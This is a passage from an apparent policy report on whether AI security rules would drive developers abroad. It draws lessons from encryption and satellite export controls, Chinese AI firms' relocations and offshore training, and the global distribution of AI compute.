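| Legal move | What it could escape | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listing shares in London as well as New York | Nothing | All American rules |
| Moving the only listing abroad | Some duties to report to American investors | Rules on models, chips and exports |
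| Adding a foreign parent while the work stays | Rules limited to companies with an American parent or headquarters | Rules on American subsidiaries, sites, sales and exports |
| Having a foreign subsidiary own and train the next model | Rules limited to American companies or American data centres | Export controls, rules on sales and rules that cover subsidiaries |
| Selling control to a foreign fund | Possibly rules based on American ownership | Foreign investment review, and the other rules on American operations |

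Moving the parent company abroad could even add to a developer's burden. If the government restricted exports of model weights, American staff might need a licence to send the weights to a parent in Dublin. Government work would also become harder. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, has to run its American business under a security agreement that limits the parent's access to classified work. A developer with an Irish parent might have to accept a similar agreement to keep its Pentagon contracts.

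Setting up a foreign subsidiary is the most promising of these moves for a developer, because it could escape a badly drafted rule while most of its researchers stayed in California. California's S.B. 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates when deciding whether the developer is large, so a company can't avoid the heavier duties on large developers by splitting into small pieces. A federal law could borrow the swaps regulator's test and cover every subsidiary in an American parent's accounts, together with any model that people in the United States help to train. A developer would then need both a foreign parent and foreign researchers to escape the law.

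## What encryption and satellite controls did to American industry

National security controls on encryption and satellites resemble AI security rules more closely than pollution and banking rules do. The United States led both industries when it imposed the controls. In the 1990s it limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad, and in 1999 it began to treat commercial satellites as munitions again. Foreign competitors grew in both industries, but very few American companies moved out of the country.

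### Limits on the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The key's length, measured in bits, determines how many numbers an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the total, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the same rules that cover weapons, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A company could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get stronger encryption, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*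 (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts.

The Clinton administration then moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed keys of up to 56 bits. In return, a company had to submit a plan for products with "recovery features" (Federalist Society, *Encryption Technology*). These features would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

The export rules also weakened products sold in the United States, where the law set no limit on encryption. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with 128-bit keys in American shops but limited the version on its website to 40 bits, because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the website version because it was easier to get. Many companies sold the weak version of their programs everywhere, because a second version was fairly cheap to write but cost much more to market and support.

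Companies also complained that they could not predict what the government would license. Officials sometimes refused a licence for classified reasons they could not explain to the applicant. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected a "rubber-stamp" approval, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

### Code written abroad

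The controls applied to code and technical help that came from the United States. They did not stop an American company from owning a business abroad that wrote its own code. The National Research Council listed several legal ways around the controls. For example, a company could sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add encryption and resell the program from its own country.

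American engineers could not safely help with the foreign work. One large bank told the committee that an American citizen who worked on its encryption software in England might "taint" it and bring it under American controls. Companies therefore had a reason to hire foreign programmers and have them work without Americans.

While encryption exports were restricted, some American companies used programmers overseas. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. RSA, for example, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 around two programmers who had already written a widely used free encryption library. PGP also used a cheaper method. It printed its source code in books, which it could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

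All three companies kept their headquarters in the United States. They moved only the work that the rule covered, which at a software company could be the work of a handful of people.

### The survey of foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong methods, mostly with keys of 112 bits or more. An earlier survey had found 656 foreign products in December 1997, so the count grew by more than a fifth in about eighteen months.

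Part of that growth may come from a more thorough search. Five of the added products came from a Mexican company founded in 1996, which the earlier survey could have missed. The survey counted products rather than sales and did not update the 1997 count of 963 American products, so it cannot show whether foreign companies were gaining market share. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

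The survey's examples show more clearly how the controls helped foreign rivals. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. A presidential advisory group reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of Europe's internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so a limit on one feature had helped it sell whole banking systems. Other foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. Estonia's Cybernetica, for example, promised customers long keys and "no backdoors".

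Nobody knew how much business American companies had lost. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The figures ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, for products sold purely for security, to many tens of billions, because almost any computer product might include encryption. Lost sales were also hard to count, since a foreign customer who expected trouble over a licence might never ask an American company for a bid.

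Many countries already had expertise in encryption, so Hoffman and colleagues did not think the technology was slipping away from the United States. When the US government held a competition for a new encryption standard, ten of the fifteen entries came from abroad, and a Belgian design won in 2000.

### Why the government relaxed the encryption rules

In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength in almost every country once the product had undergone a single technical review. Foreign competition was one reason. Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* called the controls futile because customers could easily buy strong products elsewhere.

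The permitted keys had also become too weak to protect anyone. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. Most members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and a federal appeals panel had ruled in May 1999 that the limits on publishing source code violated free speech. The administration also had little success persuading other countries to adopt key recovery. Because the administration faced all these pressures, its decision to relax the controls is weak evidence of how much business had moved abroad.

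The controls were probably more effective than Wolfe thought. The National Research Council pointed out that few people bother to install a separate encryption program, so keeping strong encryption out of popular software could delay its spread even when foreigners could buy it elsewhere. Delay was one of the government's stated aims. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce still argued that the remaining controls could work, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

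American software companies recovered easily, or had never lost much. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, though the dot-com crash ruined many American companies too.

### Satellites return to the munitions list

Satellite makers had more to lose from a delayed licence, because a large communications satellite cost $200 million to $500 million and foreign customers placed few orders. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped review the failure without a licence, and the Pentagon concluded that they had probably led China to discover the fault in its rocket.

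Congress responded by ordering satellites and their parts back onto the munitions list from 15 March 1999. A manufacturer then needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and often to talk to insurers, most of whom were in London. The State Department refused less than 1 per cent of applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Companies mainly blamed their lost sales on slow approvals, which took more than three months on average for agreements to share technical help.

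The rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained American parts. If a French satellite had even one American component from the munitions list, its maker needed American permission to send the satellite to a Chinese launch site. This gave foreign makers a reason to stop buying American parts altogether.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. The European Space Agency paid for European replacements for some American parts, including components of a star tracker, which uses the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. One industry figure quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) argued that foreign companies would not have developed their own star trackers or radios if the United States had been a more open supplier.

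Some customers changed suppliers as well. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American rules after 1999 and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli makers. Telesat Canada and the Saudi-based operator Arabsat gave work to Europe's Astrium, partly to avoid American paperwork. The essay estimates losses of $2.5 billion to $6 billion by early 2006, counting Chinese orders and contracts that American companies did not bid for.

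### How much market share the rule cost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's study gives three measures of the American share of the world market. The revenue figures come from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, and the launch figures come from the Federal Aviation Administration.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63 per cent (1996–1998) | 52 per cent | 42 per cent |
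| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84 per cent (1994–1998) | 79 per cent | 65 per cent |
| The same, geosynchronous orbit only | 72 per cent (1994–1998) | 66 per cent | 62 per cent |

Campaigners often quoted steeper falls. Issue Number One (2012) cites an aerospace trade association's claim that the American share of satellite sales fell from 75 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The association's members also said the regulations cost them $20.8 billion a year. This exceeds what the world spent on building satellites in any year from 1996 to 2006, so the figure either covers other products or is badly wrong.

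The last two rows of the table suggest one cause that had little to do with export rules. In the late 1990s, American companies launched large fleets of small communications satellites into low orbits. Iridium alone launched 88 between 1997 and 1999. The American share was bound to fall when those projects ended. The share fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19 among large satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day.

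The timing also suggests that the rule did not cause the whole fall. A satellite usually takes two or three years to build, and the industry records the revenue in the year of launch, so most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were probably ordered before the law took effect. By 2001 the American share of revenue had already dropped by 11 of the 21 points it would lose. Slow licences could have delayed some satellites already on order, but they are unlikely to explain most of that early drop.

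Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) makes the fullest case that people exaggerated the damage. It points to the collapse in telecommunications spending after 2000, and to governments in Europe and China that wanted their own space industries whatever the United States did. The American share of revenue also recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. That recovery counts against the view of William Reinsch, a former export control official, who said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost share was gone permanently.

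The recovery is weaker evidence than it appears. The association's revenue figures include satellites bought by governments, and American military orders do not depend on whether foreign customers will accept licensing. The share might also have risen further without the rule.

As early as 2000, Via Satellite wrote that stricter controls were clearly hurting the industry, but that it might be impossible to tell how much of the decline they had caused. The State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. In the Air Force study, companies listed foreign subsidies and "buy European" policies among their difficulties.

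American makers probably lost orders because of the rule, especially from China, but far fewer than the fall from 63 to 42 per cent suggests. In the Air Force study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was about 17 per cent of the foreign sales they did make, but just over 1 per cent of their total sales.

### Few American space companies moved

The best count of departures comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), which collected answers from 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations. Of these, 995 exported space products or services under the controls. Only 19 respondents said the controls had led them to move production or research abroad, while 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

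Most of the 19 companies had opened a separate foreign site rather than leaving the United States. One very large company kept a full production line in France for all its customers outside the United States. Other companies earned money abroad without building anything there. One licensed its designs to foreign manufacturers to stay in business, although it expected them to become competitors.

The survey could not reach companies that had left the country completely, and respondents who disliked the rules had a reason to blame the rules. Neither problem is likely to reverse the result. Moving a satellite factory is expensive, and American space companies had good reason to stay because most of their sales were to the Pentagon and other domestic customers. Foreign customers provided between 6 and 10.5 per cent of the industry's sales each year from 2003 to 2006. Total sales grew by 44 per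 cent over that period, even as the industry lost foreign orders.

### The reform of 2014

In early 2013, Congress let the president revise the satellite rules. The government published new rules in May 2014 that returned control of most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department, a change that SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) called fundamental. The transfer took effect that November. Exporters could send many of these items to NATO members and other close allies without a licence, but China remained off limits.

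By then the ITAR-free satellite had almost disappeared. Hoffner reports that Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the product by 2013. An American investigation found that its best-selling model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers had provided them without the necessary licences. Even an established European manufacturer with a strong commercial reason to avoid American technology had failed to do so.

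Hoffner thinks other motives explain the reform better. American defence spending was falling, so the government wanted commercial sales to support the industry. Congress could accept looser rules because they still kept satellites out of China.

### What carries over to AI

The encryption and satellite controls both restricted foreign sales, so they are a good guide to AI rules that do the same, such as the June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. They are a poorer guide to a waiting period or a duty to protect model weights, which would raise costs at home without blocking foreign sales.

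A rule aimed at foreigners can easily reduce what Americans get too. Netscape's American users got weak encryption because offering one version was simpler than offering two. Anthropic's American users lost two models in June because of an order about foreigners.

Foreign rivals could also win business beyond the restricted feature, as Brokat did with banks. If an American developer had to remove a model's ability to find software flaws before selling it abroad, a foreign bank that needed that ability might turn to a foreign supplier and buy its customer service and programming tools there too. A bank can change AI providers in months, while a satellite operator may keep a satellite for fifteen years, so AI customers would switch much faster.

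An AI developer could copy the encryption companies by funding a separate team in London and keeping its American staff away from the work. That team would need far more money than RSA's programmers in Australia did, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, whereas a few people with ordinary computers could turn published mathematics into a good encryption product. A rival would also have to keep spending as the frontier moves. New foreign competitors should therefore appear much more slowly in AI than they did in encryption, and they may find American chips as hard to replace as Thales found American satellite parts.

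Satellites are closer to AI in cost than encryption is, but in 1999 American manufacturers faced experienced foreign competitors. Two of the five companies that dominated the market were European, and a customer who disliked American rules could buy a comparable satellite in France. An AI customer has a similar choice only where a foreign model is good enough for the job. Several already are for ordinary office work, so an American developer could lose those customers quickly. A customer who needs the best model has fewer alternatives, at least while American developers stay ahead.

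Which country gains the business also matters. Most of the orders American companies lost under the satellite rules went to Europe, so the technology stayed mainly with allies. AI restrictions could instead send customers to Chinese models. The 2014 reform offers a way to reduce that risk, since it loosened satellite controls for allies and kept them for China. A similar exemption in June 2026 might have let Anthropic keep serving Canada and Britain, provided it could check who its users were.

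## Chinese AI companies that moved abroad

Security rules, most of them American, have already pushed some Chinese companies to move AI work abroad. The United States limited which chips Chinese companies could buy and which Chinese companies Americans could fund. Both limits gave these companies a reason to operate outside China. Manus, a small company, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, while much larger developers kept their researchers in China and rented chips abroad.

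### Manus moves to Singapore

The start-up Butterfly Effect was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports with little supervision. It built Manus on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, instead of training its own frontier model, so it had no large training clusters to leave behind.

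That spring Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark, according to Blockport's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2B Manus Deal*. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train the most powerful AI models and required them to report some smaller AI deals. Semafor reported in May that the Treasury was asking about Benchmark's investment. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, partly because Manus relied on other companies' models. Chatly's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2 Billion Manus AI Acquisition* notes that Senator John Cornyn nevertheless objected to American money reaching a company with Chinese links.

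In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Chinese media reported at the time that Manus was moving about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China and laying off most of the others. O'Melveny describes such moves as a way for Chinese technology companies to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions.

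The Treasury rule was probably only part of the reason Manus moved to Singapore. The rule also covers companies that are at least half owned by Chinese citizens, wherever they have their headquarters, so moving would not by itself have exempted Manus. The move also gave Manus easier access to foreign customers and to American models that their developers do not sell in China.

The move succeeded at first. By the end of the year Manus reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20 per cent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta bought it in late December for about $2 billion, four times its valuation in the spring. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

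### How Beijing reversed the sale

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The ministry investigated whether the companies had complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country.

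On 27 April the commission issued a one-line order that prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the acquisition (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity, which suggests that officials did not care where the company was registered. Officials gave Meta and Manus several weeks to reverse the purchase and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

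Manus's separation from Meta took longer than that. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, half of what Meta had paid (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus warned users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. By early September it was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make the Chinese technology group Tencent its largest shareholder.

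Manus is still based in Singapore, but it could not keep its American buyer. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Chatly, the commission had initially approved the move to Singapore, and the trouble began when Meta and Manus completed the sale without first notifying Chinese authorities. If that is right, Beijing tolerated the relocation but objected to the company being sold to an American owner.

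Beijing could enforce its order because it had leverage over both the founders and Meta. The founders were in China and could not leave. China blocks Meta's social networks, but Meta still earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers there, mostly advertisers trying to reach buyers in other countries. A founder who had stayed in Singapore and sold to a company with no Chinese revenue would have been much harder to stop.

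*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on other Chinese founders, who may decide to leave earlier. Chinese officials have less reason to call a company's technology Chinese if the company starts in Singapore and never employs engineers in Beijing. China would still lose that company, but no one would record it as a departure.

### Training in rented data centres

Since October 2022, American export controls have kept China's large developers from buying the best American chips. The licence requirement also covers their foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the controls applied to whoever received the chips, so a Chinese developer could, for example, rent time over the internet on chips that a Malaysian company had bought legally.

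The Wall Street Journal described one such project in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training an AI model. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and planned to train the model there and take the results home.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that two larger companies, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, were also training their newest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls tightened. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

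Data centre staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many developers now train abroad and run the finished models at home. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) explains that training needs the most computing power, while Chinese data centres can handle the lighter work of answering users. Training is also easier to move abroad because its location doesn't affect customers, who would notice the delay if each answer had to travel from another country.

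The most prominent case is an accusation made in July 2026 by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. He said that the Beijing developer Moonshot had trained a model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around American controls. He also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's abilities by training on large numbers of the model's answers. The claims followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in several tests and beat them in some. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to using technology and trade as political weapons.

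Even if Moonshot rented the Thai cluster, it may not have broken the law. Caijing reports that renting compute in South-East Asia was mostly legal at the time. A customer could still commit an offence if it was on an American blacklist and had no licence, if it hid its real owner from the supplier, or if it smuggled the chips into China.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese training happens abroad. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data centre capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, but that includes American cloud companies and ordinary computing. A New York Times analysis gives a closer measure of Chinese use. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* that it found at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand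 had Chinese customers or builders with some Chinese ownership. American banks, funds and pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies behind such centres. However, a Chinese customer might use only a small part of a building, or use it for something other than training. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market.

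### American rules on remote access

American law restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover Chinese companies renting them, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear power over rented compute. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. IAPS supports the bill but thinks the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal from June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

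The department acted before Congress did. In August its enforcement staff reportedly began looking into how Chinese companies used foreign data centres. By early November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter rules, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported. The new rule took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, is rated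 at about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. The Jakarta cluster's total is at least seven times the threshold. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several places. Separate sites would be of little use for training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the developer connected the sites, their chips would be counted together under the rule.

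Two other parts of the rule look easier to exploit. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what people see on online shops and social networks. ByteDance needs such systems, and a landlord in Johor might struggle to tell whether a rented cluster is being used to recommend videos or train a chatbot. The rule is also weak against centres that already have their chips. Those serving large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, after which they may "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about these existing arrangements contestable. The threat of restrictions would do little to deter an owner who never expects to buy another American chip, but most owners will want newer chips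 within a few years.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

The early effects went beyond Chinese customers. Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to a report of 1 December in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Lawmakers in Washington were trying to add more export controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026). It is too soon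 to know whether Chinese developers will train less abroad or find data-centre operators willing to take the risk.

### China's limits on leaving

Beijing's threat was meant to defend Chinese companies' ability to train AI models abroad, but it has been much less willing to let people, technology and ownership leave China.

Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they decide the departure could endanger national security. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also informally told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report described a general ban on foreign travel, but a researcher who needs permission to attend a conference in California will find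 it hard to accept a job there.

China controls technology exports separately, through a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence, or not at all. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology and some AI interface technology to the list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer. Similar controls could apply to a start-up whose engineers take their code to Singapore, even if they never sell it.

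The third point of control is foreign investment. In April 2026, shortly before the Manus order, the National Development and Reform Commission said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly American investment. That makes it harder for a start-up to do what Manus did, which was to raise American money, move its headquarters abroad and then sell to an American buyer.

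These limits make the Chinese cases weaker evidence of how many companies would leave if they could. Few large Chinese developers have moved their headquarters, perhaps because they prefer to stay, because Beijing would stop them, or because renting chips abroad already gave them most of what they wanted. A developer that can train in Johor while its researchers stay in Beijing has less need to ask permission to move.

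### Whether American developers have similar reasons

American developers don't have the reasons that Chinese companies had for going abroad. ByteDance went to Malaysia for chips that it could not buy for its own data centres, but an American developer can buy the same chips at home. Manus wanted access to American investors, customers and models, which an American company already has.

If Congress imposed a long waiting period on training inside the United States, an American developer could avoid it by copying the Chinese method, keeping its researchers in San Francisco and renting a cluster abroad. The Chinese cases show that this works, even if engineers have to carry the data there on hard drives. They also show that a government may take years to respond. Chinese companies lost access to the best chips in October 2022, and the American rule on renting them came just over four years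 later.

Congress could regulate American developers much more easily than Chinese ones. The United States has no authority over researchers in Beijing, so it had to control their work indirectly, through chip suppliers and foreign landlords. But it could order a company in San Francisco to follow the same training rules everywhere. The November rule already applies to customers based on where their ultimate parent is headquartered, and Congress could use the same test in a law on training.

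The Manus case is a poor guide to what would happen if an American developer tried to move its headquarters abroad. Manus could move about 40 people and keep its product running because other companies had trained the models it used. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to move thousands of employees or rebuild its teams, and would still need somewhere to train its models. The US government also has no routine power to summon founders and keep them in the country while it reviews a sale, although it has other ways to block a departure.

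The November rule gives American developers a new reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. An American company can put advanced chips in Malaysia or Brazil without the new licence. If it moved its legal seat and headquarters to Singapore, it would lose that exemption and might need American permission to equip a data centre there.

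## How far computing power ties developers to the United States

Chinese developers rented chips in Malaysia because they could not buy the best ones for use at home. American developers already have most of the world's supply in their own country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

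The research group worked this out mainly from customs records, which are unusually informative for AI chips because nearly all the advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The American share seems to be rising. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reported that it reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study that used a different method, put the United States' share of the computing power in its data at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent.

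The American share of compute would probably have fallen if American rules had been pushing it abroad. But there were few strict rules, so these figures mainly show where companies build when they are free to choose. They also give a baseline for later comparison. A sharp fall in the American share after a new security rule would be a warning sign, though not proof that the rule caused it.

### Location, ownership and use

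A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and do work for a company from a third. If Microsoft built a data centre in Norway and rented it to OpenAI, a law on training inside the United States would not cover the site. A law requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers would cover it because Microsoft owns it, and a law on American developers would cover it because OpenAI uses it.

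The American position in AI compute is about as strong by ownership as by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter. The 71 per cent is close to the 72 per cent for location only by coincidence, since some of the five companies' chips are abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American hyperscalers often build in other countries, but it does not estimate how much.

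OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the computing power they used in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips that month, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These are central estimates with wide margins of error.

China's share depends heavily on the measure. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak. By Epoch AI's separate count of owners, Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

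Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish where a company is headquartered from where its work happens. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies have one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link alone gives a government control. The United States is unusual in having both links to most of the world's AI compute.

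### What makes compute hard to move

A data centre is expensive, and a developer that moved abroad could take little more than the chips. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost about $18 billion and drew roughly 691 megawatts when TechSpot, a technology news site, described it. A developer that rents computing power is tied more by long contracts like Anthropic's.

The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American generating capacity, but it would be about 25 per cent of Japan's, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Japan, France or Britain could host a few very large sites and perhaps one frontier developer, but would have to build a huge amount of generating capacity to take in the whole American industry.

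Even a country with spare power may lack the lines to deliver it. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026). Many American developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site, since a crew can install gas turbines within weeks of delivery. Xie and colleagues expect such private supplies to provide 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. Burning gas on site is easier in Texas or Abu Dhabi, which have plenty of gas, than in most of Europe, which imports it.

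Construction is fairly quick. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds that the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years. But Epoch AI's data on construction speed cover American sites, where builders have had the most practice, so a country attempting its first gigawatt site might well take longer.

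Money cannot quickly solve a shortage of chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that one company does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make essentially all of the fast memory, and one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Akimitsu argues that the danger from such bottlenecks is losing the part altogether, because a higher price would barely change the cost of the finished product. A developer that moved to Norway could afford to pay more for chips but could not operate without them.

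Chip factories already produce nearly as many AI chips as they can. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, therefore assumes that new data centres in Europe would draw chips from elsewhere, mostly the United States, rather than add to the world's total. A developer that left the United States would have to redirect chips it had already ordered or outbid other buyers, and American export controls could block both. Chinese chips are no substitute, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

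### Why old data centres matter less each year

Existing chips alone would not hold developers in the United States for long. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips running today would make up about 30 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two. An American developer could leave its existing chips where they are, until they need replacing in a few years anyway, and still have most of its compute abroad by the end of 2028 by putting new chips in other countries.

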